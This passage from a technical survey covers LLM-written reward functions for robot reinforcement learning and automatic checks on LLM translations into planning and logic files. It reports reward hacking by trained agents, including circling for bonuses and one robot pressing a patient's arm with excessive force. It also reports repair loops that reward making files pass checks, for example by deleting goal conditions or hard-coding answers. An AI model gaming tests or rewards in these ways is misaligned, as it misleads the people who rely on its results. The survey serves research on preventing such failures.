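Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which a person's comments on each result replaced both *F* and the automatic report. The task was again to make a humanoid run, and GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round.

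The first function rewarded forward speed, with penalties for falling and for using energy, and the robot moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, the robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck walking. With the third function, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped its earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore the dropped penalty. The fifth function was the final one.

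Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who weren't involved in the research two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained on the reward that *F* had selected. A large majority preferred the robot shaped by comments, which ran a bit slower but looked safer and more stable. The reward that scored highest on *F* therefore didn't produce the running that most of these viewers preferred. The study was small and compared only two robots on one task.

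Most of the comments needed no technical knowledge, but for the last one the person had to compare two versions of the code to notice that a penalty had disappeared. The final version still contained an error. One line is meant to penalise the robot for having both feet off the ground, but it reads entries 54 and 55 in a list of 108 measurements. In the simulator's source code, those entries hold the forces at two joints, and the readings from the force sensors begin at entry 75. This is a grounding error, because the line refers to the wrong measurements. The comments still improved the gait because the person was judging how the robot moved.

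### Real robots

A simulated robot can overstrain its motors without breaking them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that policies that do this or move unnaturally often get a higher *F* in simulation, so the search favours reward functions with no safety terms.

DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt, asking GPT-4 for reward terms that encourage stable and smooth movement. GPT-4 can then balance these terms against the rest of the reward from the beginning. Engineers could instead add a safety penalty to the finished reward function, but too large a penalty makes the robot overly cautious. DrEureka still selects the candidate with the highest *F*, so the instruction makes cautious candidates more likely but doesn't guarantee that one is selected.

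The system also prepares the robot for differences between the simulator and the real world:

1. It tests the first trained policy in simulations with different physical properties, such as more or less friction, and records the range in which the policy still works.
2. GPT-4 uses these ranges to choose which properties to vary during training, and by how much.
3. The learning algorithm trains new policies under these varied conditions, and the researchers try them on the real robot.

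On real terrain, a four-legged robot trained this way was 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed reward and human-chosen physical settings. Another learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes at a time. These results are stronger evidence than a simulated score, because performance in the real world also depends on things that nobody included in *F*. But people still chose speed and distance as the measures, and a test on a real robot comes after the search, when a bad policy can do damage.

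### Better search in 2026

Eureka's search takes a lot of compute, and a good component can get lost when GPT-4 rewrites the whole function. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce the compute needed by splitting a task into short subtasks, each with a simpler reward. To avoid losing good components, *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each component as a separate module and builds reward functions as weighted sums of modules. It keeps modules from successful rounds and returns to the previous collection if a round goes badly.

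Liu, Wang and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and a third system, RF-Agent, on 17 of Eureka's tasks. All three systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026. MLREF's average was 25.2% higher than the next best system's on the seven tasks that the paper classes as locomotion, and 6.6% higher on the ten manipulation tasks.

The methods were more evenly matched on individual tasks than on average. Eureka had the best mean score on eight tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three, and many of the differences were small. Much of MLREF's lead in the first group probably comes from the drawer task, where it succeeded 99.7% of the time and Eureka 39.7%. That task had already produced one of the extreme normalised scores in 2023. MLREF also trained about as many policies per task during the search as Eureka did (81 compared with 80).

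The choice of language model affected MLREF's results more than the collection of modules did. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced the results to an average of 41% of their original level, while removing the collection reduced them to 73%. Better models and better searches both raise the score on *F*, but neither corrects an *F* that leaves out part of the instruction. MLREF relies on *F* more than Eureka does, because it also uses the scores to decide each module's weight.

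## How generated rewards fail, and who judges success

Eureka discards any reward function that leads to a poor score on *F*, the human-written measure of success, so it doesn't need to identify what was wrong with the function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied these faults in reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds, such as DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The simulator rewards only reaching the goal, so the generated code adds bonuses along the way. The two common faults were bonuses that added up to more than the reward for reaching the goal and misuse of the simulator's interface. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to matter.

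### Small bonuses that add up

Suppose a robot gets 1 for finishing a task and 0.1 for every step forward, and an attempt ends when the robot finishes or after 300 steps. A robot that finishes in 20 steps scores 20 × 0.1 + 1 = 3, while one that drives in circles until time runs out scores 300 × 0.1 = 30. Discounting narrows the gap, but with γ = 0.99 circling still scores 9.4 and finishing only 2.6. The best policy is to keep circling for as long as possible.

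One function that Haiku wrote for DoorKey had this fault. It gave a reward of 0.02 for each forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Another function gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, so holding it for 25 steps added as much as the one-time reward of 0.25 for opening the door.

Human experts make the same kind of mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experienced practitioners designing rewards. They typically set the reward for each action according to how good it seemed in that situation. This often produced an invalid reward, because the learning algorithm maximises the total over time. A forward step does look slightly better than standing still, and the problem appears only when the rewards are added up over 300 steps. The experts also fitted their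 rewards too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings.

### A form of bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that can't cause this problem, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might say how close the robot is to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then:

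γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose the hallway has a potential of 1, the kitchen has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Going from the kitchen to the hallway gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Going back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore adds up to zero, no matter how often the robot repeats it. Code that instead gives 0.9 for getting closer and deducts nothing for turning back would reward the robot again on every trip.

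The same cancellation works along any route. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are:

```
(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2))
   = γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)
```

The intermediate terms in the sum of the bonuses cancel. If the potential is zero when an attempt ends, or if the task goes on forever, only −Φ(*s*0) remains. This amount is the same for every behaviour that starts in the same state, so the bonuses can't change which behaviour scores best.

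The functions in the study by Wang and colleagues had no such guarantee, because neither the prompt nor the code required this form. Haiku wrote one-time bonuses, per-step rewards and penalties for standing still. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still make a detour worthwhile. A system could avoid this problem if the model wrote only Φ and a fixed program calculated the bonus. Even then, the robot would at best learn the optimal policy for the original reward. If that reward penalizes entering the bedroom too little, the shaped version has the same flaw.

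### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward. Some generated functions misread the numbers, and others used data fields that didn't exist. These are grounding errors, and they depended heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues supplied a complete description of the interface, an automatic check found no unknown fields or invalid action numbers in any first or final function. (It might still miss a valid number used with the wrong meaning.)

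Bonuses that were too small were harder to identify, because when an agent learns nothing, the reward may be too weak or training may have failed for another reason.

### Can a diagnosis repair the reward?

Wang and colleagues built a repair loop around these faults:

1. The model writes a reward function, and an agent trains on it for a trial period of 500 attempts.
2. A program looks at the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns that bonuses may be accumulating. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak.
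3. The model receives its old code, the results and the warnings, and writes a new version. There are at most three such rounds.
4. A new agent trains on the final version for 3,000 attempts.

In one DoorKey run, the success rate in the trial periods rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%. The first revision had removed the reward for holding the key.

The table shows average success rates over ten runs for four of the nine grid-world tasks. "No shaping" means the agent trained on the simulator's own reward.

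| Task | No shaping | First attempt by the model | After repair | Human-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap (get past lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms (find a goal in one of four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without added bonuses. On DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, the repaired rewards did far better than the first attempts, which at first looks like strong evidence that diagnosing a fault helps the model fix it.

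But the repair prompt also contained a general list of mistakes to avoid, which the prompt for the first attempt lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore tested versions of the loop with less information. When the prompt gave only the numerical results, without the list, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular function, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap between this version and the full system could be due to chance.

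They then ran a stricter test. They generated the first function from a prompt that now included the full interface description and the list of mistakes, and started repair from that function.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
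| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Repair may still help, since five of the six averages rose and ten runs per row is a small sample. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six stayed the same, but four changed runs are too few for the test to give a significant result, even when all four improve.

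The result undercuts the claim that the diagnosis repairs the reward. Much of the original gain came from telling the model about the interface and common mistakes, which a developer can do before the first attempt. Trying several candidates also worked about as well as diagnosis, with the same number of model calls and training attempts. Haiku averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor when it wrote two functions, revised the better one twice without any diagnosis and kept the best of the four.

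The diagnosis can also do harm when the measure of success is wrong. Wang and colleagues first used the same warnings on two simulated running tasks that have no definition of success. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero in every round and kept warning that the agent was exploiting the reward, and the model removed useful parts of the code in response. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, training with the repaired rewards produced a score of 525, compared with 882 for the same amount of training with the simulator's own reward.

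### Comparing behaviours instead of scoring them

For many tasks, nobody can easily write a formula for success. A person may still be able to watch two attempts and say which is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgments to test a reward function before any training. Their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how far a reward function and a person agree on the ranking of behaviours. If there are no ties, it is:

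σ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

*P* is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement, −1 for complete disagreement, and about 0 for a reward function that ranks at random. (A longer version adjusts for ties.)

Muslimani and colleagues describe a reward function that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is better than staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky driver) form six pairs. The reward function ranks five of them as most people would, so the coefficient σ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The one disagreement is over whether to accept a 10% risk of crashing.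 Because the coefficient counts every pair equally, a high value can hide a serious fault.

Adding potential-based bonuses to a reward function doesn't change the coefficient, provided that the behaviours in each pair start from the same state. A reward function therefore doesn't score lower for including bonuses that make learning easier without changing the goal.

In a study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues showed each person two reward functions at a time and asked which better matched an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. With only the code and the ranking, they chose the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well it matches the ranking, they were right 93% of the time. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient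 in Two Acts* (2026), people tuned reward functions by hand. With the coefficient, they produced better agents and reported 30% less mental workload, but participants still went through about 40 versions.

### A racing agent without a fitness function

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient in a system that has no *F* during the search. (This is a different team from Eureka's, mostly at Sony AI.) The aim was to train a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from one instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Good sportsmanship is hard to put into a formula, so models and a person judged the driving instead. Each round had five steps:

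1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions.
2. A filter calculated the coefficient of each function, using the preferences collected in earlier rounds, and kept the best five.
3. A learning algorithm trained one agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, which can process images, described the agents' driving two at a time from video and game data. A language model then chose the better agent in each pair, and a program combined the choices into a ranking.
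5. A person watched the top agent and wrote comments, which went into the next prompt.

After four rounds, the researchers trained agents on the final reward function and had them race from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They compared these agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with an expert-designed reward. An agent was valid only if it spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole process ten times for each version of the system.

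| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, with a person's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, but a model writes the comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system matched years of expert work in some runs, with a few written comments from a person. Without that person, seven of the ten agents broke the limits.

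The model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the humans agreed with each other. But choosing the better of two agents doesn't establish that either is acceptable. If all five agents cut corners, one still ranks first, and somebody has to point out the problem. The automatic comments were poorly suited to this because their prompt asked for a neutral summary and forbade any opinion on whether the driving was good or bad. A more critical prompt might have closed part of the gap.

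The model also depended heavily on the game data. With video alone, its agreement with the human judges fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A robot in a real kitchen may not have such precise data about its surroundings.

The filter probably contributed little. In a separate test, the coefficient predicted which reward functions would produce better agents only after the researchers had collected about 100 preferences. The system collected ten per round, so the filter had no preferences to use in the first round and 30 in the last.

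### When the model also writes the measure of success

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed the person entirely. Their system, LEARN-Opt, resembles Eureka, but a language model also writes *F*. Given a description of the robot and the task, the model proposes a way to measure performance, then writes one program to calculate the measure and another to rank the candidates. The system does this three times, and in each round it selects the best reward function by a vote among the three resulting rankings.

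Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They then graded the final reward functions with human-written measures that the system had never received. They also tested a version that used those measures during the search.

| Task and human measure | Simulator's own reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Average run with human measures |
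|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing: squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Robot arm: share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The best of the ten runs beat the simulator's own reward on four of the five tasks, but the average run was worse on all five. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times and keep the best result. But they used the human measures to identify the best result. The system is meant for users who have no such measure, and those users would have no reliable way to choose among the ten reward functions.

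Human measures made a large difference for the quadcopter and the four-legged robot, but little or none for the others, and the pole-balancing result got worse. Eureka also had the human measures, and its average run was still worse than the simulator's own reward on every task. The small model therefore probably accounts for much of the poor average, and a current model might do much better.

### One model as writer and judge

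A human-written *F* is useful partly because it comes from a second reading of the instruction. Suppose a translator and a judge each overlook the bedroom rule one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but they could both miss it up to one time in ten if the same ambiguous sentence or incomplete description misleads them. Two copies of the same model reading the same text are likely to be closer to the second case.

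*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems with and without human-written scores. Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate reward functions for every system. Two of the systems, ERA-S and ERA-U, differ only in how they rank these candidates. ERA-S uses the reward function people wrote for each benchmark task, while ERA-U uses Opus 5's ratings of how well each agent completed the task. Across 21 simulated tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of six earlier systems, most of which used human-written scores.

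The loss from using a model as judge was therefore modest in these tests. However, people had used the benchmark scores to design ERA-U, and the final comparison used the same scores. If a score leaves something out, the comparison can't show whether either system took it into account.

Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained agents, and some that had scored highly looked much less impressive. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. People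 had written these reward functions, so having a human author doesn't guarantee that a reward function is good either.

Watching the robot also has limits. For simple arm movements, such as pressing a button, the two raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task matched the benchmark scores closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 for tasks that involve assisting a patient and 0.26 for the humanoid tasks. A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, and a model that judges from images has the same difficulty. The study recommends giving such a judge the relevant measurements, for example the speed if the task is to move fast. But somebody has to know beforehand which measurements matter, such as how hard the robot presses on the itching patient.

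During the study, a model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result of the task. People noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips and rendered them again from a better angle.

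## What automatic checks catch and miss

Developers usually judge a reward function by training a robot on it. For planning files and temporal-logic formulas, several existing programs can run checks in seconds, before any robot moves. The standard ones check for faults in the file or conflicts with the domain file. They don't take the instruction as input, so they can't check whether the file matches it, and some pipelines add a language model at the end as a critic.

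### A goal with one condition missing

Suppose the map lists every door in both directions and the instruction is "take the bottle to the pantry and come back to the kitchen". The translator leaves out the second half:

```
correct   (:goal (and (at bottle pantry) (robot-at kitchen)))
written   (:goal (at bottle pantry))
```

Language models do make this mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists forgetting part of a statement among their faults as translators. Rosa and colleagues run their checks in a fixed order, and this file would pass every check before the critic:

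1. The parser finds that the text is well formed.
2. The domain-conformance checker finds that `at` is a declared predicate, that it takes an item and a room, and that the file declares both objects.
3. The planner finds a four-action plan that ends with the bottle in the pantry. With the correct goal it would have needed six actions.
4. The plan validator, VAL, replays the plan and confirms that it reaches the goal.

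The robot then delivers the bottle and stays in the pantry.

VAL adds little in this sequence. It checks the plan against the same files the planner used, so it mainly tests whether the planner worked correctly. In every run that Rosa and colleagues report, the share of files with a valid plan was the same as the share with any plan.

The table gives an error that each check catches and one that it misses. The last two rows are tests for temporal-logic formulas.

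| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | A missing bracket | A predicate that the domain file doesn't declare |
| Domain-conformance checker | `(at pantry bottle)`, which has the room and the item the wrong way round | `(on b a)` instead of `(on a b)`, because both are blocks |
| Planner | A starting state with no door into the pantry | A starting state with a door that the house doesn't have |
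| Plan validator | A plan that uses a door missing from the file | A plan that uses a door found only in the file |
| Satisfiability test | F(in_bedroom) ∧ G(¬in_bedroom), which no behaviour satisfies | G(¬in_bathroom) when the person said "bedroom" |
| Triviality test | in_bedroom → F(in_bedroom), which every behaviour satisfies because F includes the present | F instead of G in the alarm rule |

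The satisfiability test usually checks only the formula, so it passes G(¬in_bedroom) even when the robot starts in the bedroom, unless somebody adds the starting state to the test.

Wrong translations very often pass all of these checks. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 write 484 problem files for Planetarium tasks with sound descriptions. Of these, 71 were wrong, but none of the wrong files caused an error when run. For formulas, Quansah and Bonnah report that the parser caught 8.7% of their system's wrong translations, the satisfiability test 12.3% and the triviality test 7.4%, which left 71.6% undetected. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) attribute false assurance about such systems to this combination of valid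 syntax and wrong meaning.

### A language model as critic

A critic could catch the missing trip back to the kitchen, because it receives the instruction along with the files. In Rosa and colleagues' pipeline, it also receives the results of the earlier checks. The researchers instructed it to accept if all of those checks succeeded, unless it could identify a concrete contradiction or omission. This default is risky because a file with a missing condition typically passes all of those checks.

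Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, comparing each file with the instruction rather than the reference. The critic was GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the files.

| Critic's verdict | Faithful, by human judgement | Unfaithful, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the human judgement in 13 of the 24 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. It accepted 9 of the 17 faithful files and 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones, so its verdict said very little about whether a file was faithful. With only 24 cases, though, the result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The researchers also chose the cases to cover different kinds of output, so the table doesn't show how often the critic errs in normal use. They audited only GPT-4.1-mini, and a newer model may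 well be a better critic.

One of the three unfaithful files came from a task about a planetary rover. The instruction was to take a soil sample, transmit the data and recharge the battery as few times as possible. The file had the right goal but left out the requirement to minimise recharges, and the critic accepted it.

In a warehouse task, the critic rejected a correct file as contradictory because the file listed a crate as both "clear" and standing on another crate. In that domain, "clear" only means that nothing stands on top of the crate.

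### Accepted files that differ from the reference

Rosa and colleagues also ran the full sequence of checks, including the critic, on 60 tasks with numbers or durations. The translator had up to two rounds of repair. The table compares the share of files the pipeline accepted with the share that matched the reference.

| Model | Worked example in the prompt | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
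| GPT-5.5 | No | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 97% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7 | No | 93% | 25% |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100% | 22% |

For these domains, the researchers had only the strict comparison described earlier, which also rejects harmless differences. For example, a file that minimises twice the fuel used would presumably not match a reference that minimises the fuel used, although both rank all plans in the same order. The results therefore don't establish that the models mistranslated at least three quarters of the tasks. The true share of faithful files could be close to either the left-hand figure or the right-hand one.

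The results on the Planetarium tasks are clearer because the equivalence test for them ignores harmless differences. Without a worked example, the pipeline accepted 30 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 files, but only 16 of the 60 were equivalent to the reference, so at least 14 of the accepted files described a different task. For Opus 4.7, the pipeline accepted all 60 files and all 60 were equivalent, but 58 of them had been right on the first attempt, so the model's output hardly needed checking.

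Sometimes the reference is at fault, or the text that goes with it. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of Planetarium's 6,172 floor-tile tasks have descriptions that contradict their reference files. A bug in the template puts the robot's own name where the tile should be, as in "The robot is at tile robot1", and states every relation between neighbouring tiles backwards. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 matched the reference on none of the 58 faulty tasks in the sample, because they had faithfully translated what the text said. With corrected descriptions, Haiku matched 52 and Sonnet 49. (The sample that Rosa and colleagues used can't have contained any of these tasks, or Opus 4.7 would not have matched all 60 references.)

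### What a repair loop rewards

Many pipelines send a rejected file back to the language model with the reasons for the rejection. Suppose the planner finds no plan because the starting state contains no open door into the pantry. The model may have left out an open door, or the door may really be locked, which would make the task impossible. The planner reports the same error in both cases, and adding an open door to the file removes the error in both.

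Feedback generally pushes a translation towards whatever the check measures. A solvability check rewards solvable tasks, including the wrong ones, even if the translator has no intention to cheat. Laule and colleagues print one repair prompt that begins, "You are an expert at fixing unsolvable PDDL domain and problem files." The wording implies that every unsolvable task comes from a faulty file.

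The loop in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* stops as soon as the planner can solve the file. With a retrained version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the loop raised the share of well-formed files that were solvable from 30% to 38%, but the average overlap between the generated and reference facts rose only from 29% to 32%.

A repair loop can also damage correct files. Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on 60 tasks from three other domains, Depot, Logistics and Satellite. After repair, the number of files that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34, while the number the pipeline accepted rose from 24 to 25. With a worked example in the prompt, matches fell from 43 to 39 and accepted files stayed at 29. Only the strict comparison was available, so some of the altered files may still have described the right task.

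In the run without a worked example, 11 of the final files matched the reference but failed the acceptance test. The critic was probably the main reason for these failures, since a file that matches a solvable reference should pass the planner's check. When a pipeline rejects a correct file, it keeps prompting the translator to change it.

In one loop that Vaccarino and colleagues tested, a language model reviewed its own file for mistakes and then rewrote it. Across 2,400 Planetarium files from four models, this corrected 159 wrong files but introduced errors into 254 correct ones. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.3%.

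Their own system, DRAGO, replaces the review with fixed rules. For example, a program compares the number of objects in the description with the number in the file, and tests whether the robot could ever achieve each fact in the goal. The language model rewrites the file only if a rule finds a fault, and the system keeps the new version only if it has fewer faults. It also rejects any rewrite with fewer goal conditions than before, so the model can't make a task solvable by deleting the difficult part.

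DRAGO fixed 104 of the 2,400 Planetarium files and broke 12. In a wider test that included logic puzzles and scheduling-type problems, it broke 1.3% of the initially correct files, compared with 11.8% for self-review. Accuracy on Planetarium rose from 61.2% to 69.4% for Gemma 4 31B and only from 79.7% to 80.3% for Sonnet 4.6, but the faulty descriptions had capped the possible score at 80.7%.

The ban on deleting goal conditions protects only conditions in the first draft. If the translator left out `(robot-at kitchen)`, the rules detect no error and DRAGO leaves the file unchanged. Vaccarino and colleagues say such omissions are the main kind of error the system misses.

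*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes more informative feedback for problems with no solution. The solver extracts a minimal set of statements that contradict each other, and the model has to reconcile them with the original text. This limits the repair to those statements, though the model still chooses which to change.

### Checks with a second source of information

A check can catch an omission only if it uses information about the instruction that doesn't come from the same translation, such as example behaviours that a person has labelled beforehand. For the bottle errand, the person could mark "delivers the bottle and returns to the kitchen" as right and "delivers the bottle and stays in the pantry" as wrong. The goal that omits the return accepts both, which exposes the error.

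The VLTL-Bench benchmark supplies labelled behaviours of this kind for temporal-logic formulas, and English and colleagues suggest using them as feedback for the translator. For planning domains, the plan and landmark feedback that Oswald and colleagues tested works in a similar way. Using both kinds of feedback with search raised GPT-5-nano's average domain score from 46% to 66%, but raised the score of DeepSeek's chat model only from 44% to 48%.

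Examples reveal only the errors they cover, and a model can satisfy them without correcting the underlying mistake. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) tested whether models could repair a specification after receiving every example the specification got wrong. A model could have passed by hard-coding the expected answers, so an audit scored the repaired versions on examples the models hadn't received.

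Another option is to translate the instruction twice and test each version's plan on the other, much as Oswald and colleagues do with domain files. If only one version requires the trip back to the kitchen, the other version's four-action plan fails when tested on it. The failure doesn't show which version is right, since the stricter one may include a condition that isn't in the instruction. Rosa and colleagues propose testing plans between generated and reference files as future work, so no gain has been measured for problem files yet.

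Comparing translations works only if they don't share mistakes, and repeated attempts by one model often do. Vaccarino and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 translate 500 hard logic problems three times each. The three attempts disagreed on only 7 problems, although the model got about 23% of the answers wrong. On Planetarium, choosing automatically among three attempts raised the average accuracy of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 from 68.9% to 69.7%. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised it only to 71.9%.

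Translations by different models are likely to be more independent than repeated translations by one model, though not completely. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning benchmark, combines translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but still warns that shared misreadings may remain.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model diagnoses which of the three steps failed and repairs it. For 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced equivalent formulas 45% to 67% of the time before repair and 79% to 86% after.

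These gains are in agreement between the two formulas, which doesn't guarantee that either is faithful to the instruction. If the first formula leaves out the trip back to the kitchen, an accurate English translation of it will too, and the second formula will match the first. Repairing the second or third step can also make the formulas agree without changing the one the solver will use.

Agreement between the formulas is still some evidence that the translation kept the rule's meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the original rules with their English back-translations. It flagged a serious change of meaning in 16% of the cases where the formulas agreed and 29% of those where they didn't. These rates are rough because the small model also makes mistakes. The difference may arise because a rule that is hard to translate causes errors at every step.

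The second translation can come from fixed rules instead of a language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses such rules to derive the possible readings of a sentence in first-order logic. The system certifies the language model's formula if a solver shows that it is equivalent to one of these readings. Fixed rules don't accidentally drop a condition, but they cover only part of ordinary English. The system may abstain when the rules can't fully analyse a sentence or the solver can't decide whether the formulas are equivalent.

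## Bounding the error rate and knowing when to abstain

If a model writes the same formula nine times out of ten, the formula is probably more reliable than one it writes only twice. But a developer still doesn't know how often formulas with that level of agreement are wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses instructions with known translations to turn this rough signal into a guarantee.

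### An example with nine instructions

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version of the method. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and then follows four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of instructions with known correct answers, none of which the model saw in training.
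2. Choose a score that is higher the more unusual an answer looks to the model.
3. Score the correct answer to each calibration instruction, and set a threshold that roughly a share 1 − α of these scores don't exceed.
4. For a new instruction, return every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration instructions and α is 0.2. The model translates each instruction ten times, and a formula's score is the share of the ten translations that differ from it. In order, the scores of the nine correct formulas are:

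0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, **0.6**, 0.9

With *n* instructions, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.6. The model now translates the alarm rule from earlier ten times:

| Formula | Times written | Score | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(*a* → (¬*k* U *c*)) | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| G(*a* → (¬*k* W *c*)) | 4 | 0.6 | Yes |
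| F(*a* → (¬*k* U *c*)) | 1 | 0.9 | No |

If the new instruction comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct formula is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It doesn't exceed the threshold in at least eight of those ranks, so the returned set contains the correct formula with a probability of at least 80%, or at least 1 − α in general.

The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the sets become larger and less useful. If the threshold in this example rose to 1, the set would include every possible formula.

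### Building a formula one piece at a time

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robot instructions. GPT-4o builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. The prompt at each step contains the instruction, the robot's skills, the rules for writing propositions and the formula so far.

The system repeats each prompt ten times and uses each answer's share as its confidence score. In a simplified example with five answers, the instruction is to pick up a red box and place it in storage, and the formula so far is "F(". Two answers name the red box, one names a red package, one names a green bottle, and one is malformed. The system discards the malformed answer and merges "package" with "box" because the words are similar enough, so the red box gets 75% and the green bottle gets 25%.

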